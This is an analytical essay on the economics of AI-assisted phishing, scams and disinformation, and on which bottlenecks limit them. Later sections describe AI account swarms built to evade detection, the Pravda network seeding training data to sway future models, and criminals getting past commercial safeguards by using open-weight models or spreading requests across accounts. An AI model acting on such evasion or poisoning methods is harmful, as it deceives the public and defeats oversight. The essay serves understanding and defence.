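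A thief who gets into an account may also be unable to get money out of it, as Herley (2014) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Banks can reverse most transfers once someone discovers a fraud. Thieves therefore need money mules, who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that no bank can recall. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. Herley concluded that the supply of mules, rather than stolen passwords, limited this kind of fraud. That would explain reports that stolen logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar.

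If this explanation is right, cheaper writing should produce much more text but not much more harm, and criminals should put their effort into accounts and money mules. The steady share of breaches that begin with phishing fits this prediction, as does the fake-invoice gang Scripted Sparrow's dependence on a large network of bank accounts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items in their collection could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found simple fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated ones in its record of misinformation about the 2024 US election. Little of this material was text, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

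Kapoor and Narayanan add that the demand for misinformation limits its effect. People look for stories that fit their beliefs, so additional false stories compete for the same readers, most of whom already agree with them.

The explanation is less convincing for abuses that did require skilled labour. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 Barracuda report in which spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails, although personalised emails work much better than generic ones. One obvious possible explanation for this rarity is that each target required hours of research.

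*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different paper from the DC Weekly study of the same name, disputes that cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or promotional to reduce legal and reputational risks. Social context also affected whether their content reached people. Fear of a scandal could restrain a domestic campaign even if it can buy accounts cheaply, but it would do less to restrain a foreign operation that uses fake identities.

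### What an extra click is worth

We can test this explanation with click rates from the Braunschweig trial, where emails personalised by language models drew 100 clicks per 1,000 emails and generic emails drew 39. Personalising 1,000 emails at $0.03 each costs $30, so the 61 additional clicks cost about $0.49 each.

The estimate of three cents per email covers only web searches and computing. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on the searches and estimated that renting a graphics processor for about 50 hours would cost $100, which they spread over 4,010 emails. They left out the web domains, the sending server, the work of building the system and everything a criminal has to do after a victim clicks. Elsewhere they give a budget of $150 for emails to 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents each.

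The figure of 61 clicks is also too high, because the two groups of recipients were not comparable. Among recipients who had public information about them, personalisation added about 45 clicks per 1,000 delivered emails, which raises the cost to $0.67 per additional click.

Whether the expense pays depends on what happens next. Let *q* be the share of emails that get past filters, *m* the share of clicks that yield money, *G* the sum stolen each time and *K* the cost of cashing out. The extra profit from personalising 1,000 emails is then

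1,000 × *q* × 0.045 × *m* × (*G* − *K*) − $30

Only the 0.045 and the $30 come from the trial. The other values in the table are assumptions, and each row after the first changes only the values named in it. The formula also assumes that a click on a personalised email is as likely to yield money as a click on a generic one.

| Assumptions | Extra clicks | Extra profit per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
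| All emails arrive, 1% of clicks yield $500, cashing out costs $250 | 45 | $82.50 |
| Only 0.1% of clicks yield money | 45 | −$18.75 |
| Cashing out costs $450 | 45 | −$7.50 |
| Filters stop 90% of the emails | 4.5 | −$18.75 |
| Each theft yields $50,000, and cashing out costs half of it | 45 | $11,220 |

An email that costs three cents can therefore lose money if one of the later steps goes badly. For thefts as large as those in the last row, the cost of writing hardly matters, and it hardly mattered before language models. The human expert in the trial spent seven minutes on each email. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 1,000 such emails would cost about $2,330 and draw 242 clicks, compared with 104 for the same number of machine-personalised emails. The additional 138 clicks would cost about $17 each.

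On these figures, a fraudster whose clicks are worth less than $0.67 should send generic emails, and one whose clicks are worth more than $17 should hire the expert. Language models help most with attacks between those values, such as the one in the first row of the table, where each click is worth $2.50.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains why people in this middle range used to be fairly safe. An attacker who spends effort on each target needs targets of above-average value. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so such an attacker ignores nearly everyone else. Personalisation that takes little effort could end that protection, so the work of writing and research did limit this kind of fraud, even if it was not the only limit.

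*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* estimates that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This estimate comes from an economic analysis rather than data from criminals, and the table shows how strongly such estimates depend on the costs incurred after a victim clicks.

### Why crude scam emails can pay better

Better prose can reduce a scammer's profit. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country, even though many people associate Nigeria with this scam.

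Herley argues that the email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes a person's time. The scammer loses money on people who answer, then grow suspicious and drop out. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so mostly the very gullible reply.

Let *G* be the net gain from a victim who pays and *C* the cost of a conversation with someone who does not. Answering every reply is profitable if the share of repliers who will pay is greater than

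*C* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose that *G* is $2,000 and *C* is $20. The scam is then profitable only if more than about 1% of the people who reply end up paying. If a chatbot handles the correspondence for $0.10, the threshold falls to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The table applies these invented costs to two versions of a scam email, each sent to a million people.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit with human correspondence | Profit with a chatbot |
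|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 10 | $18,200 | About $20,000 |
| Polished | 5,000 | 15 | −$69,700 | About $29,500 |

Automated conversation therefore weakens Herley's argument considerably, but the argument could still hold. Suppose a person still has to take over just before the payment, and a tenth of the people who never pay get that far. At $20 each, the polished email would earn about $19,500 and the crude one about $19,800. Herley singles out people who back out at the last step as the expensive mistakes, and a chatbot that keeps doubters talking could produce more of them.

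If scammers automate their correspondence, their opening emails should become less outlandish, which researchers could check in archives of scam email. However, Herley inferred scammers' motives from what would be profitable, and some scammers may just be copying old templates. The argument also does not apply to phishers who use a fake login page. The page collects a thousand passwords as easily as ten, so they have no reason to put off sceptical readers.

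Herley also suggested wasting scammers' time with fake victims, because scams with few real victims are very sensitive to false leads. A chatbot that poses as a victim could do this cheaply, but it would be much less effective against a scammer who also uses a chatbot.

### Defences that look past the wording

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that varying the text of phishing emails might make them slightly harder to detect, if it makes any difference at all, because email filters also take into account the sender and any link or attachment. Messages that get through still face the phishing protection that web browsers have had since the mid-2000s and operating systems' safeguards for downloaded files.

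If this explanation is right, attackers will invest in clean accounts and internet addresses rather than in prose. The spam tool AkiraBot fits this prediction because it relied on paid CAPTCHA solvers and many internet addresses as well as a language model. Review sites that catch fakes from how accounts behave also fit it. Martin Shelton, who trains journalists in digital security, accepts in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* (2026) that AI is involved in a significant proportion of phishing and can make it more effective, but he advises that the core defences against email phishing still apply.

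The side test in Braunschweig, in which the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, seems to contradict this. Czybik and colleagues attribute the result to the human-like quality of the text. Another plausible reason is that the links in their trial led to a harmless training page. If the test emails had the same links, the filter had no malware or fake login page to find. A criminal's link would give the filter more to detect, at least after the first reports.

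Varied wording could still matter if filters recognise copies of a known message. If, for example, filters stopped 90% of identical generic emails but only 80% of personalised ones, then at the Braunschweig click rates, 1,000 personalised emails would draw about 21 clicks and 1,000 generic ones about 6. The difference in filtering would double the ratio of personalised to generic clicks, even though the emails were no more persuasive.

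Defences that check senders and links are weakest against business email compromise, which may need no link and can come from a hijacked account. Other defences work whatever the email says. A second login check can make a stolen password useless, and limiting what each account can reach reduces a company's losses when someone is fooled. BIFOLD reports that the Braunschweig researchers want organisations to assume personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

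### Abuse that nobody notices

Known cases tend to involve careless people, such as the bot operators who posted ChatGPT's refusals. Perhaps competent abuse is common but goes undetected. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes how this could happen with networks of fake accounts. Investigators usually find such networks because the accounts behave too much alike to be independent, but a model can give each account its own slang, profile picture and posting rhythm.

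If a lot of abuse is hidden, people should miss most machine-written text in blind tests, and random samples should contain far more of it than lists of known cases suggest. Both are true of some kinds of text. The markers at Reading missed 94% of the machine-written exam answers, and shoppers could not tell ChatGPT's product reviews from real ones. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their list of 78 election cases may be short because it misses many, but add that the German Marshall Fund's list is similar in size, with 133 entries over a longer period. That similarity is only weak evidence that few cases are missing, because both lists depend on what people noticed and can miss the same cases.

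For fraud, however, hidden authorship is only a partial explanation. It can explain why investigators can prove so few cases of AI fraud, but not why complaints about business email compromise stayed at roughly the same level from 2022 to 2024, since a company notices that $50,000 is missing whoever wrote the email. Much more of the abuse involving fake reviews and covert propaganda could be hidden, because the people they mislead may never find out.

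The theory that abuse is widespread but hidden becomes impossible to refute if a failure to find abuse counts as evidence that the abusers are skilful. Someone who believes that a platform is full of hidden propaganda should say in advance how much they expect to find in a random sample checked against account data.

### Agents could do the remaining work

Schroeder and colleagues accept that influence operations have often failed, but expect this to change. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work on several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these accounts, test a very large number of small variations on a message, and spread the ones that work.

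Schroeder and colleagues use the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as their main historical example of how cost and slow human work limited influence campaigns. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the lack of measurable effects from Russian accounts in 2016 to argue that people exaggerate how well online disinformation persuades voters.

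The main question is whether more labour can attract more attention. The *Science* article argues that it can, because agents could map a social network, find receptive communities, join them and win followers over months. They could also like and repeat one another's posts to make an opinion look widely shared, and people often adjust their views to what their peers seem to think. These tactics would directly address the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan consider decisive. But readers' time is limited, so if many rival campaigns ran swarms of agents, they would have to compete for it.

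The authors expect these harms mostly where platforms reward engagement without checking who is behind it, and they mention trends that could reduce the harms, such as a move to smaller communities and verified news outlets. Platforms have mixed incentives, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but too many could drive real users away.

The evidence so far shows that models can do more of the labour, but it doesn't show that AI swarms have gained large audiences. Heiding and colleagues found that their automated phishing tool built an accurate profile of its target in 88% of cases. But Dark Clark, the furthest-reaching operation OpenAI has exposed, still paid human researchers.

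Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people predicted waves of AI disinformation when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and that no such waves followed. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely only on text becoming cheaper to produce, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts about agents that manage accounts and build relationships, which the earlier models could not do. Machine-written bug reports to the curl project went from mostly junk to often useful in less than a year, so the absence of swarms of these agents up to now is fairly weak evidence about 2027.

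The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of clumsy websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are mainly meant for software that collects text for training language models, and that the operators want future models to repeat their stories. The design of the sites supports this guess about their purpose, but it does not show how much the articles have influenced any model.

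### What safeguards hold back

AI companies monitor use, ban offenders and train their models to refuse some requests. If these measures explain much of the gap, abuse should be rarer or clumsier among people who depend on the best commercial models, and determined criminals should move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

The fox8 bots posted refusals from their language model, which shows that safeguards sometimes interrupt abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have banned hundreds of accounts, so some people get caught, but nobody can count those who gave up or never tried.

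The personalised emails in the Braunschweig trial came from small open-weight models, which shows how much an attacker can do without a commercial one. Safeguards also did not stop OpenAI's GPT-4o from producing the generic email, or the invented profiles and sample phishing emails that Czybik and colleagues used to fine-tune their local model.

Refusing such requests is hard to justify because a conference invitation, for example, is harmless until someone adds a malicious link. A company has to judge the user's purpose from other requests, which a careful criminal can spread over several accounts. Safeguards may still lower the quality of attacks. In a small comparison, ChatGPT built better profiles than the local models, so criminals who avoid it for fear of exposure end up with worse profiles. This disadvantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

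### Why cheating and bulk spam spread fast

Language models changed abuse most quickly where the text itself is the product and the abuser already has a way to deliver it.

| Abuse | What the abuser needs besides text | How much cheap text helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on essays | A place on the course, which the student already has | A great deal, because the essay earns the mark |
| Bulk spam | Address lists, servers and a few buyers | A lot with wording, less with delivery and sales |
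| Junk bug reports | An open form and a reader who has to check | A great deal, until the project changes its rules |
| Fake reviews | Accounts that look like customers, often a purchase | Some, mostly where reviewers need not buy anything |
| Phishing and payment fraud | Delivery, a way past login checks, money mules | Most where personal research used to cost too much |
| Disinformation | Credible accounts and an audience | Mostly with volume and translation |

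Students who cheat with a language model face only one of the obstacles that slow down fraudsters, the risk of being caught, and that risk has been small. They already have a login to the university's system, and a marker must read what they submit. They have no filter to evade, unless the university uses a detector, and no stolen money to launder. Their reward is the mark, and a model's essay often earns a good one. Safeguards hardly apply, because asking for help with an essay is a legitimate request.

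Spammers also had a way to reach people before language models arrived. Herley treats spam as an attack with a cost per recipient close to zero, so sending a badly worded message costs almost nothing. Spammers can therefore easily hand the writing to a model, and the machine-written share can rise quickly even if the amount of spam and the money it earns do not. Delivery and sales still limit the business. Herley cites estimates from before ChatGPT that spammers worldwide earned a total of tens of millions of dollars a year, and that a network responsible for a third of all spam earned its owners about $2.7 million.

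When the text itself is the product, a defender can change how it is submitted or rewarded instead of trying to recognise machine writing. Junk reports to the curl software project largely disappeared after it stopped paying for bug reports, although better AI tools probably contributed. A university can similarly move an assignment into a supervised exam room. Email inboxes are harder to protect this way because their owners want strangers to be able to write to them.
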